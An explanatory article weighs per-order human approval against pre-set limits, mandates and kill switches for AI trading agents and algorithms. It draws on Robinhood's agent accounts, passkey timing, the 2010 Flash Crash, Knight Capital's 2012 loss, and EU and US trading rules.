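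The approval that follows appears to be a button press by someone already logged in. If the customer opened the app with a fingerprint, even a minute earlier, that check covered only the log-in. In a dispute, the broker would have its own record of the button press but no passkey signature on the order.

A tap protects against an agent's mistake about as well as a fingerprint does, since the protection comes from the customer reading the order. It is weaker against another person who has the unlocked phone or software that can operate the same screen. Brokers may accept this weakness for trades because a bad order usually leaves the proceeds in the customer's account, while a bad payment sends money out of it. The dynamic linking rule in European law likewise covers payments but not share orders. Scalable's ban on withdrawals by agents fits the same reasoning, although a thief could still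 lose the customer a lot of money by trading badly.

### How many customers use trading agents?

The number of agent accounts at Robinhood is growing quickly from a small base. The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 by early July 2026. Robinhood reported over 150,000 on 29 September, and the November version of Finder's review gives a figure of about 200,000. That is about 0.7% of Robinhood's customers with funded accounts, who number 28.7 million according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Robinhood misses profit estimates after crypto slump*.

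The sums are also modest. Finder reports more than $1.6 billion in trades through these accounts since May, or about $8,000 per account. That total counts the same money again each time an agent sells one share and buys another, so the average balance could be much smaller.

Agents also make far more requests than any person could review. Robinhood reported almost 30 million uses of its tools per day in September, or about 200 per account. That figure includes requests for prices and balances, which would be pointless for a customer to approve. Requiring approval only for orders interrupts the customer much less often.

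Neil McDonald, US chief executive of Moomoo, another trading platform, estimates that agents could execute about 20% of its trading volume by the end of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. McDonald has an interest in the product's success, and a small number of customers whose agents trade constantly could account for that share. None of these companies' figures include the proportion of customers who leave approval switched on, which would be the best measure of whether Robinhood's default makes a difference.

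### What US officials have asked for

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, which includes advice on human involvement, came out before Robinhood's launch. Wealth Professional's *AI agents can now trade your stocks* describes the report as a call for new ways of supervising agents. But Robinhood states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents its customers connect. FINRA's advice therefore offers those customers limited help unless a regulator decides that the broker must also supervise outside agents.

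Seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee raised this problem in a letter of 23 June to Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. The group, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, asked 13 questions and requested a response by 31 July. According to Finder, the lawmakers argued that brokers could avoid the usual investor protections by describing agents as third-party tools. They asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and urged the SEC to return to a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' use of predictive software.

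The letter was a request for information and did not require anyone to obtain approval. In November, Finder still described the rules for agent trading as unfinished.

Until September, Robinhood could point out that customers had brought their own agents. The lawmakers' question became harder to answer that month, when Robinhood began providing an agent inside its own app, with its own tools and a menu of models. In the testers' agreement, Robinhood called this a "first-party experience" but attributed the agent's output to the company that supplies the language model. It also denied that the agent gives investment advice, on the grounds that the customer configures the strategy and directs the trades.

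A broker that only carries out a customer's orders generally has fewer duties than one that recommends investments or manages a portfolio. If the customer has read and confirmed a purchase of 500 shares, the broker can argue that the customer made the decision. The argument is weaker if the customer asked for "a portfolio of AI companies" and the broker's own agent chose the shares, the quantities and the moment to buy. Brokers therefore have a legal reason to ask for approval of each order, apart from preventing mistakes. That reason gives them little incentive to make customers read carefully, because an approval given carelessly supports the broker's argument nearly as well.

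### Information that the customer must see before a trade

Disclosure rules can pause an order even where no rule requires approval. Before every securities transaction, Scalable Capital provides cost information or a standard document describing the product, as it does for orders in its app. Each piece of information has its own reference, and someone must explicitly confirm it. The bank does not specify whether the agent could do so. If the agent could, the customer might never see the costs, so the separate approval in the app still matters.

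Robinhood dealt with the same problem differently in its terms for employee testers. It warned them that with approvals off, they might not see prices, disclosures or confirmations, whether or not the law requires Robinhood to display them. Testers had to accept this as a voluntary choice and look the information up later. These terms did not apply to customers, but any broker that lets an agent trade unattended faces the same difficulty, because information about costs is most useful before a purchase, and a customer who isn't looking at a screen won't see it in time.

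### The case for approving each order

Robinhood warns that an agent's strategy may move quickly and be difficult to monitor or stop in real time. This is a good reason not to rely on Robinhood's push notifications, which arrive after each trade.

Some evidence also suggests that language models are worse at deciding how much to buy than what to buy. Hong describes a test, published in June 2026, in which the investment firm Elm Wealth gave four AI models old front pages of the Wall Street Journal, withheld what the markets did next, and had the models place simulated bets. Over roughly 200 sessions, Claude beat human players in 76%, ChatGPT in 63%, Grok in 51% and Gemini in 43%. The models' training data could have included the outcomes, which would inflate these scores.

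The models' bets were far too large. On average, their stock positions were worth 7 to 12 times their capital. At those sizes, a 5% fall in the market would cost a buyer 35% to 60% of his capital, and a 9% fall would cost 63% to 108%. According to Elm, the US market has moved by over 5% on 23 days since 2000 and by over 9% on seven. The models could explain the standard formulas for sizing a bet but failed to apply them.

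A person who saw that an order was worth twelve times their account would probably refuse it, but a simple borrowing limit would probably block it too. Brokers do not lend nearly that much on an ordinary US share account. The Elm result is therefore better evidence for hard limits than for approval of each order. Approval adds more when a trade is within every limit but wrong for the customer, for example because he is about to need the money for a house.

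Approval is also poor at catching faults spread across many orders. The Wall Street Journal report describes a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in which researchers asked AI models to design general investment strategies. The models favoured concentrated portfolios, highly valued shares and companies that appear often in the news, and they did not appear to outperform passive benchmarks. A customer might approve ten technology shares one at a time, each for a sensible reason, and end up with a portfolio he would have rejected as a whole. An approval screen could help by showing each industry's share of the account after the trade.

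The House letter also raised the danger that many agents learning from similar data may buy and sell the same shares at the same time. Irene Aldridge, a former quantitative trader who studies AI and markets, told the Journal that such crowding could make prices more volatile. The Journal compares this to 2007, when several computer-driven funds rushed to sell at once and suffered heavy losses. No individual customer can detect the crowding, because each sees only his own order, which may look reasonable.

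### The case for delegating within limits

The customers the Journal interviewed valued agents largely because the agents could trade without them present. Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old investor and content creator, uses an agent to search records of options trades for large, aggressive purchases that probably come from institutions. The agent scores what it finds, checks the best candidate against a list of criteria and buys, in the hope of profiting while the price is still moving. Ahrens said this strategy would be nearly impossible without an agent. If the agent had to wait for him to look at his phone, the price might stop moving before it could buy.

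He also reported that his account had grown from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months. One trade, in two options contracts on the chip maker Micron, returned over 500%. This is weak evidence for delegation, because a few months of gains that depend heavily on one trade could be luck, and investors with large losses may be less willing to talk to a newspaper.

Angel Gutierrez, a full-time options trader, makes a stronger argument against requiring approval. He built an agent that scores contracts to decide when to sell, and described it as "a software version of me with no emotions". Suppose he decides on a calm day to sell a contract once it has gained 40%. If the agent then needs his approval to sell, he can hold out for more, which is what he built it to prevent. Requiring approval assumes that a customer judges better when approving an order than when giving the agent its instructions, but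 the opposite may be true for someone who tends to panic or get greedy.

An investor can delegate only some tasks to AI agents. Colin Edsman, a hairstylist and stay-at-home father, runs three agents from his laptop. One searches for promising investments, another checks his positions before the market closes, and the third writes a weekly report. Searching and reporting cannot lose money directly, so he could let those agents run without approval and approve only trades.

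The separate account is the main protection for customers who switch approval off. A customer who puts $1,000 into it can lose at most $1,000 if the agent buys shares without borrowing. But Robinhood's testers could open theirs as margin accounts, which let customers trade with borrowed money, and the agreement warned them that they could lose more than they had put in.

Robinhood's next planned feature, Loops, will let an agent repeat an instruction around the clock, and Robinhood suggests using it to look for opportunities overnight "while you sleep". The version that employees tested could run a task as often as every minute and place one or more trades each time. With approvals on, which is the default, a trade that the agent finds at 3 a.m. has to wait until the customer wakes up, so customers who want the agent to trade while they sleep will have to turn approvals off.

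## How long does an approval take, and which trades can wait for it?

If an agent finds a trade at 3 a.m. and the customer wakes at 7 a.m., the approval takes about four hours, though the fingerprint check takes only a few seconds. The broker's server first sends a notification. The customer then has to notice it, read the order, decide, and pass the fingerprint or face check before the phone sends the signed approval back. The two messages usually arrive quickly, but there is no limit on how long the customer may take to notice the notification, since the phone may be in another room or the customer may be on a flight.

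### How long people take

Large technology companies have timed one of these parts, the check on the device, but only for logins. *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025), from the FIDO Alliance, pools data from companies including Amazon, Microsoft and PayPal. Logins took an average of 8.5 seconds with a passkey and 31.2 seconds with other methods, such as codes sent by text message. Passkey logins also succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 63% for other methods. Google's figures from May 2023, as listed on the reference site Passkeys Glossary, are 14.9 seconds with a passkey and 30.4 with a password. The FIDO Alliance promotes passkeys and took its data from companies that had already adopted them, so its averages may favor passkeys, but passkeys were much faster in both sets of figures.

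These times do not include judging an order. Someone logging in already knows what they want to do, while someone approving a trade has to read the agent's proposed order and decide whether it makes sense. Adults read about four words a second, so a 30-word screen giving the share, the quantity, the price limit and the total takes seven or eight seconds. The decision may be immediate, or it may take an afternoon if the customer wants to consult someone. A total of ten seconds is therefore optimistic, because it assumes that the customer is already watching the screen, receives a short and familiar order, and agrees at once.

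### How long machines take

Exchanges measure their delays in microseconds, or millionths of a second. NYSE reports that in the first quarter of 2026 the median delay at its gateway, where members' orders enter, was 34 microseconds with its faster message format. Only one order in a thousand took more than about 4.8 milliseconds. The average passkey login takes 250,000 times as long as the median gateway delay.

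Some trading firms react almost as fast as the exchange's equipment allows. At Eurex, a German derivatives exchange, about ten firms respond to new market data within 2,830 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) in the most active products, according to Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025). The exchange's equipment takes at least 2,787 of those nanoseconds, leaving less than 43 for the firm's computer.

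Firms pay for this speed to win races. When news moves a price, an offer posted a moment earlier becomes a bargain, and fast firms try to take it before the firm that posted it can cancel. Aquilina and colleagues studied these races on the London Stock Exchange, using records that include failed attempts as well as trades. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) reports that they found about one race a minute in each large company's shares. A race typically lasts five to ten microseconds, and races make up about a fifth of trading volume. Six firms account for most of the wins and losses.

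A person cannot take part in a race that lasts ten microseconds, but most investors don't need to. An order can wait as long as the reason for it lasts. A firm trying to cancel an old offer has only until a rival's message arrives, while someone buying shares for retirement may have years.

Some sudden price moves also end before anyone can respond. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) describes crashes lasting less than 650 milliseconds and upward spikes lasting less than 950 milliseconds in prices from 2006 to 2011. It attributes them to an abrupt shift from trading by a mixture of people and machines to trading by machines alone.

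In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) searched 100 heavily traded US stocks for price moves of more than 0.8% in one direction that took more than ten trades and less than 1.5 seconds. They found 526 in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 moves, 444 were in American Airlines on 28 January, during a short squeeze (a rush by investors who had bet against a share to buy it back). Without those 444, the count still nearly doubled.

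Henrichs and colleagues give machines a smaller role in explaining the price jumps. The largest jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading, which suggests that few orders were waiting near the current price. People and programs can both create such a gap by cancelling orders, and a large order from either can set off the jump just as easily. The researchers did not have the full list of waiting orders, so they could not directly confirm that few were waiting near the current price.

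Many of these events occur just after the market opens at 9:30 a.m., so a customer who approves the night's trades over breakfast may send them all into the market when it is most fragile. In most cases the price was still near its extreme 50 to 100 trades later, so a customer who bought at the top of a spike could not count on a quick recovery.

### How many people would it take?

The number of people needed to approve every order is the number of orders per second multiplied by the seconds each approval takes. At ten seconds each, 2,000 orders an hour require 20,000 seconds of work, or 5.6 hours, so the firm needs at least six people approving without pause. If each spends 70% of the time on approvals, it needs eight.

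Six people could just keep up with the average rate of orders, but orders arrive at uneven intervals. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and approval times that vary around an average of ten seconds, an order would wait an average of about 18 seconds before one of the six began to read it. With eight people, the average wait falls to about one second. If a firm has few enough approvers to keep them all busy, most of its orders will therefore spend longer in the queue than being reviewed.

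If each approval takes ten seconds, a program that sends one order every millisecond would need 10,000 people approving without pause, or about 14,300 if each spent 70% of their time approving. Hiring that many people would be impractical, and their approvals would still delay every order by ten seconds.

At ten seconds per approval, an individual customer whose agent placed one order a minute through Robinhood's planned Loops feature would face 390 requests in a 6.5-hour trading day and spend ten minutes of every hour approving them. A customer whose agent trades once a week would spend under ten minutes a year.

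### What happens to the price in the meantime?

A simple model of share prices, the random walk, treats each movement as independent of the ones before. Under this model the typical movement grows with the square root of time, so a delay four times as long doubles it. A share with an annual volatility of 30%, a common level for a single company, typically moves by about 30% in a year. A trading year of 252 days, each 6.5 hours long, contains 5,896,800 seconds. The typical move in ten seconds is therefore:

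30% × √(10 ÷ 5,896,800) ≈ 0.039%

Traders call this about 4 basis points, a basis point being a hundredth of one percent. Longer waits have these effects on an order for 500 shares at $40:

| Delay | Typical price move | Effect on a $20,000 order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4 basis points | $8 |
| 30 seconds | 7 basis points | $14 |
| 5 minutes | 21 basis points | $43 |
| 1 hour | 74 basis points | $148 |

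"Typical" here means one standard deviation, and the price stays within that range about two-thirds of the time. The price is as likely to fall as to rise, so a customer who buys for reasons unrelated to the next few minutes loses nothing on average by waiting. A fund that restores its planned mix of shares once a month can easily accept a move of 21 basis points, because the same share typically moves by almost 9% over a month.

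A market maker cannot accept a ten-second delay. Such a firm offers to buy and sell the same share all day and earns the small difference between its two prices. Suppose it offers to buy at $39.99 and sell at $40.01. The share's value typically moves 1.6 cents in ten seconds, so about half the time it will have moved beyond one of those prices. If the value rises to $40.03, faster firms buy at $40.01 and the market maker loses two cents a share. If the value does not move, the market maker earns one cent a share. A firm that needed a signature to change its prices would keep making the losing trades, because its rivals choose when to trade with it.

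Many uses of AI agents fall between these two. An agent may read a company announcement and recommend buying before the price adjusts, so waiting for approval reduces the average profit. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), a law firm's guide for brokers and advisers, warns that people will struggle to review such recommendations before others using AI act on the same opportunity. Debevoise still advises firms to have a qualified professional evaluate each recommendation independently, with a second person's approval in sensitive cases. A firm that follows this advice will miss some profitable trades. That may be acceptable for an adviser who must be able to explain why a purchase suited the client, but it would defeat the purpose of a fast options-buying agent like Dean Ahrens's.

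### Price limits and expiry times

A price limit caps how much more the customer pays if the price rises during a slow approval. If the screen shows $40 a share and the approval covers a price of up to $40.09, the customer pays at most 9 cents a share extra.

The limit protects the customer from a bad price, but the trade may not happen. In the random-walk model, if the customer takes five minutes to respond, there is about a one-in-seven chance that the price will be above the $40.09 limit and the order can't be filled at once. With a limit of exactly $40, the chance is one in two. If the order isn't filled, the agent can ask again with a higher limit, but the customer has to read a second request, and the price may move again in the meantime.

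A limit on a purchase protects only against a rise in price. Suppose the company issues a profit warning while the request is waiting, and the share falls to $34. An order to buy at up to $40 is still valid and will be filled immediately once approved, even though the agent recommended it before the bad news. To reduce this risk, the request can expire after two minutes, so that the agent has to look at the market again and justify a new one. A broker could also cancel the request whenever the price moves by more than a set amount in either direction, which would catch bad news that arrives within the two minutes.

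How long a request should stay open depends on the trade. Two minutes is too short for a monthly rebalancing, because many customers would miss the notification and the agent would have to keep sending new ones. A request that stays open all day is reasonable for a rebalancing if it includes price limits.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 is the best-known case of a market moving faster than people could follow, but it began with an order that there was plenty of time to review. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of two US regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructs the day. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited version of the staff's summary.

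Markets were already falling on news of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a large mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, and the sale was a hedge to offset losses on shares the group already held. The program's target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

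Volume was a poor guide to demand. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon resold them, largely to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The selling program sold faster as volume rose, although there were few new buyers, and finished the sale in about 20 minutes. The same investor had previously made a sale of that size using both manual trading and programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

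The price fell by 3% in the four minutes from 2:41, then by another 1.7% in 15 seconds. In the last moments of the fall, it dropped 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly 500 milliseconds, according to *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (Donohue, 2010). Donohue was chief executive of CME Group, which runs the exchange. The final 6 points took 5 milliseconds and came from stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next.

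Nobody could have approved or refused those last sales one at a time, but there was time to review the original program at 2:32. A five-minute check is a small delay to a job that had previously taken five hours. A useful approval screen would have shown that the program had no minimum price. An approver might still not have objected, because the investor had chosen those settings deliberately.

### Five seconds without an approval

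At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. CME's computers stopped matching orders but still accepted new ones, and traders could change or cancel existing ones. The price was slightly higher when trading resumed, and it rose about 40 points, or nearly 4%, in the next three minutes.

No one had to authorise this. The five-second pause was shorter than the average passkey login, so a trader who received a request on a phone when it began would probably not have finished approving it by the end. People already at their screens may have sent orders, but much of the response must have come from programs. The selling program also kept running, and sold into the rising market until about 2:51.

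The pause probably helped. The regulators concluded that it eased the pressure to sell and gave buyers time to return, and CME Group (2010) credited it with the rally. But CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, and one episode is not enough to establish what the price would have done without the pause. Individual shares are a rough comparison because the stock exchanges had no coordinated pause. The New York Stock Exchange slowed its trading in the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10, but the share traded at one cent at 2:47:54. Donohue believed that orders had moved to other exchanges with fewer buyers. An approval gate has the same weakness if an agent can send its order through a second broker.

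A five-second pause is suitable when computers can fix a shortage of buyers. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the regulators judged that this pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. People then need time to learn what has happened and decide what it means. In *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, CFTC commissioner Chilton called for "deep breath mechanisms" that would briefly halt trading when prices swing too far. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of five-minute pauses for any S&P 500 share that moved 10% within five minutes. During such a pause, one person could read and approve 30 short orders, or think carefully about two or three.

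### When waiting does the harm

The Flash Crash is also the best argument against stopping for human judgement. Many of the firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to halt after a sharp price move, so that traders and risk managers could assess the situation. On 6 May many of these systems halted at about the same time. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges might cancel trades later, and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

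Each firm had good reason to be careful, but together they left the market with too few buyers, and a significant number withdrew completely. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Some firms switched to manual trading but could handle only a few of the stocks they usually traded, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. For the desk with 2,000 orders an hour, a rise of that size would increase the number of people needed to approve them from 5.6 to 56, just when each decision was hardest. Most prices returned to normal by about 3 p.m., 15 minutes after the systems halted. That interval gives some indication of how long professionals need when they don't understand what they are seeing, and it is about 90 times as long as a quick ten-second approval.

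A delayed hedge can be costly too. Suppose a fund with $1 million in shares asked at 2:41 for permission to sell futures against them. By 2:45:27 the futures had fallen by more than 5%. If approval had come then, the fund would have sold near the day's lowest price, just before the recovery, and been about $50,000 worse off than if it had sold immediately.

For other sellers, waiting would have helped. Many retail customers had stop orders to limit their losses, and these sold shares automatically when almost nobody was buying. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices 60% or more away from their earlier levels, but they did not cancel sales at half the normal price. A customer who had to approve the sale and only saw the request at 3 p.m. would have kept the shares and most of their value. If the price had kept falling, the delay would have increased the customer's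 loss.

Nobody knows at the time which kind of decline it is, so requiring every sale to wait is as hard to defend as requiring none to. A minimum price is a better safeguard for urgent sales. It would have stopped a customer's shares from selling for a penny, though the customer might have been left with shares that kept falling. The same applies to hedges, which reduce one investor's risk but can overwhelm a market, as the $4.1 billion program did.

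Cancelling an order should almost never need approval. Deutsche Börse warns its members that even microsecond delays create risk, because they slow down withdrawing an order as well as placing one. A hedge is harder to exempt because it creates a new position, but a firm can have someone approve the hedge's maximum size and worst acceptable price in the morning, before the hedge is needed.

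## What can a person authorise when orders are too fast to approve one by one?

A person can approve a program, the limits on it, and its return to service after a fault, even when it sends a thousand orders a second, too many for anyone to approve one by one. Most of these decisions come up rarely enough that waiting minutes or hours does little harm.

| Decision | What the person approves | How often | What stays unchecked |
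|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing or changing an algorithm | One version of the code, with its test results | At each release or important change | Behaviour in conditions nobody tested |
| Raising a limit | A new maximum for a trader, customer or program | When trading outgrows the old limit, sometimes within the day | Every order below the new maximum |
| Submitting a blocked order | One order that a control has stopped | Rarely, if the limits suit the business | Orders just under the limit |
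| Entering a new market | Use of the algorithm on another exchange or product | Once per market | How other traders there will respond |
| Stopping | Nothing beforehand; someone decides to halt | In an emergency | Trades already made |
| Restarting | The explanation of the fault, and the repair | After each stop | Faults nobody has found |

European law already requires a person to be involved at most of these points. The rules are in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which the European Commission adopted in 2016. It has applied since January 2018 to investment firms that trade by algorithm, and the UK has kept a version in its own law.

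A firm cannot avoid these rules by having a trader approve each order. Trading still counts as algorithmic if a computer chose the price, quantity or timing, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). The briefing is non-binding guidance for firms and national regulators.

### Releasing an algorithm or taking it to a new market

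Article 5 of the EU regulation requires a person chosen by senior management to authorise each new trading algorithm and each substantial update. The firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. The approver accepts the algorithm together with the limits that Article 8 requires the firm to set before release. These limits cover the number of products the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build up, and the number of markets it can reach.

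ESMA interprets a "substantial update", which the regulation does not define, as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, its risks or its compliance with the law. Its examples include trading on a new exchange, changing how the kill switch works, and retraining a machine-learning component. ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm can reduce this risk by comparing each version with the last one a person approved, instead of with the previous version.

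The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. In many cases several departments had to approve an algorithm before release, and at some firms a senior manager had to approve every change, however small. Many firms repeated the full review before letting an algorithm trade in a new market, even if they had used it for years. Firms also began with small pilot trades, which staff examined closely.

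Other firms had out-of-date procedures, or had never written down what counted as a material change. In some cases the firm's list of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate them. An approval gate at such a firm could verify a signature but not tell whether the signer had the authority to approve. The FCA does not say how many firms had most of these faults, so the review is poor evidence of how common they are. The FCA disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had used attestations, formal assurances from a firm, to make sure that two of the firms improved.

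### Raising a limit

The main US rule, the SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), puts automatic checks ahead of human ones. The SEC adopted it in November 2010 and explained it in the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders with mistaken prices or sizes, and apparent duplicates. The broker must run these controls itself, with limited exceptions. They apply to an AI agent's order whether or not the customer has approved it.

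People set the limits, and some firms do so carelessly. In the market access chapter of its 2026 oversight report, FINRA (2025) describes firms without adequate procedures for changing limits during the day. The gaps included failures to get approval first, record the reason, and make sure that temporary increases ended. Suppose a broker raises a customer's limit from $10 million to $50 million at 11 a.m. for one large order. If nobody lowers it, a faulty program could trade five times as much the next morning. The approval should therefore contain an expiry time, as a mandate does, so that the old limit returns automatically.

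### Submitting a blocked order

Article 15 of the EU regulation requires firms to block orders that are too large or too far from acceptable prices, and to cap the number of messages they send. A firm may submit a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade. The risk management department must verify the order and a designated individual must authorise it, which is close to two-person approval.

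ESMA advises firms not to let a trader override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, until the firm has thoroughly reviewed the limit itself. A trader may override a soft block without that consent, but ESMA recommends requiring an active step, such as retyping the order. FINRA commends firms that make staff record why they released an order after a soft block and have a supervisor review those reasons separately.

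ESMA's advice follows a 2024 review by national regulators. They began the review after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, when a Citigroup trader dismissed warnings about a mistaken order. Most firms had automatic checks, but ESMA found their practices "often divergent and not always robust".

Neither the EU regulation nor the US rule requires a fingerprint or a cryptographic signature for any of these decisions. The EU regulation requires firms to control and trace who can use critical systems. According to SEC staff guidance, brokers must restrict their trading technology to authorised persons. The US rule requires the chief executive to certify the controls every year. A name in a database could satisfy the EU requirement to record who approved a change, but an administrator might be able to edit the entry later. A signature on a hash of the approved code would be much harder to alter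 without detection.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million because of a badly installed update. This account follows the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router took a customer's order (the "parent") and sent one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled the whole amount. In July 2012 Knight was preparing the router for a new programme for retail orders at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The new code also reused Power Peg's flag, the yes-or-no setting on an order that had once switched the function on.

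Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second check.

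On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it could no longer detect when a parent order was complete. The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, averaging about 1,500 a second. Knight accounted for more than half of the trading in 37 stocks, and the price of each moved by over 10%.

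Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits or send alerts, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace them.

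Engineers looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Power Peg was still on those servers, so more customer orders set it off. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion. It later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

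### Where a signed approval would have helped Knight

Having a person approve each customer order would not have caught the fault, which was in the router. At ten seconds each, the 212 approvals would have taken 35 minutes, and the approver would rightly have accepted them all because the orders were ordinary. Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but it had no adequate check comparing the router's output with the orders it had received.

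A second approval of the installation could have prevented the loss, since the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server. But a manager who signs the instruction "install the new code on all eight servers" has no evidence that anyone carried it out. With a stronger check, each server would compute the hash of its own code and trade only if it matched the hash the manager signed, so the eighth server would have stayed idle.

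The 97 emails were not part of any approval step. Knight could have kept the router off each morning until someone approved its start on a screen that also showed the night's error messages. That person would have had up to 89 minutes to ask what "Power Peg disabled" meant.

After 9:30, only an automatic limit could have stopped the orders in time. If Knight's positions grew steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so the account passed its $2 million limit within the first second. If the limit had been able to block orders, and the loss had stayed in the same proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $140,000. An engineer could then have asked to raise the limit, and an approver would have had good reason to ask why the account had reached it so quickly.

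The attempted repair is a harder case. Article 11 of the EU regulation, which did not exist in 2012, requires a designated person to review any material change to live trading systems before it is made. A reviewer might have asked what the seven servers would run once the new code was removed. But a colleague who shared the engineers' mistaken diagnosis would probably have approved the repair, especially while the firm was losing an average of $10 million a minute. Knight needed to disconnect the router first, and the SEC criticised the firm for having no clear guidance on when to do so.

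In March 2012, Knight's chief executive also signed a defective version of the annual certification that the market access rule requires. It should have stated that the firm's controls complied with the rule, but it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The chief executive did not notice the difference, and supporting statements from eight senior employees contained a similar error. All of them believed that Knight was complying. Nobody disputed that the chief executive had signed the document, so proving it with a passkey would not have corrected the error.

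### A mandate for an agent with $100,000

Individual investors can apply the same lessons to an AI agent. Suppose an investor gives an agent $100,000 and no permission to borrow. The signed mandate lets the agent buy up to $5,000 of shares per order and $20,000 per day. The investor must approve any purchase that would exceed either limit.

| Limits in the mandate | Most the agent can spend without a person |
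|---|---|
| $5,000 per order only | $100,000, in 20 orders |
| $20,000 per day only | $20,000 a day, possibly in one order |
| Both | $20,000 a day, in at least four orders |
| Both, with expiry after two trading days | $40,000 in total |

The limit per order protects against one large mistake, such as an extra zero, but not against a small mistake that the agent repeats. An agent stuck in a loop at one order a second would spend the whole account in 20 seconds without any order exceeding $5,000. The daily limit would stop it after four orders, and the customer would receive a request to approve a fifth. Knight's loss came from small orders that its router repeated. ESMA now expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, partly to catch such loops.

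Even with both limits, the agent could spend the whole $100,000 in five trading days if the customer never checked the account. The mandate therefore also needs an expiry date or an overall maximum. If it expires after two trading days, the agent can spend at most $40,000 before the customer has to check the account.

The broker should also count an order towards the daily total when the agent sends it, as the EU regulation requires of firms, and not when the purchase goes through. Otherwise the agent could send 20 orders before any of them is filled, and each would appear to be within the limit. Knight's position limits had this weakness because they ignored orders still waiting in the market. The broker should also add up purchases without subtracting sales. Otherwise an agent that buys and sells the same share all day will never reach the limit, even though it pays trading costs each time.

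A further choice is whether purchases the customer approves count against the agent's allowance. If the customer approves a $12,000 order, the agent has either $8,000 or the full $20,000 left to spend without approval. Either rule can work, but the approval screen should show which one applies.

If the agent spends $20,000 on ordinary shares and they all fall by 10%, the customer loses $2,000, not the full $20,000. The limits don't cover sales, so the mandate also needs a minimum sale price. Without one, the agent could sell everything it has bought at any price.

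### Easy to stop, harder to restart

Article 12 of the EU regulation requires firms to be able to cancel any or all of their waiting orders immediately, which it calls "kill functionality". Compliance staff must either have access to this control or be able at all times to reach someone who does. The regulation does not require a second person to agree to the cancellation. ESMA says firms that use another company's algorithms should be able to suspend them without that company's consent.

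Knight's losses illustrate why stopping a trading system should not wait for approval. They averaged about $170,000 a second over 45 minutes. At that rate, a passkey login, which takes 8.5 seconds on average, would cost about $1.4 million, and five minutes spent finding a second approver would cost $51 million. Authenticating the people on duty at the start of their shift is better, because any of them can then stop the system at once.

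A mistaken stop usually costs much less, but it may leave a firm with half of a hedge or, as in the Flash Crash, a market with too few buyers. A kill switch cannot reverse trades, so a firm that stops trading still has to deal with the shares it holds. Article 14 therefore requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and to have another way of managing their open orders and positions. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm, trader or client behind every order, which lets them stop one program and leave the rest running.

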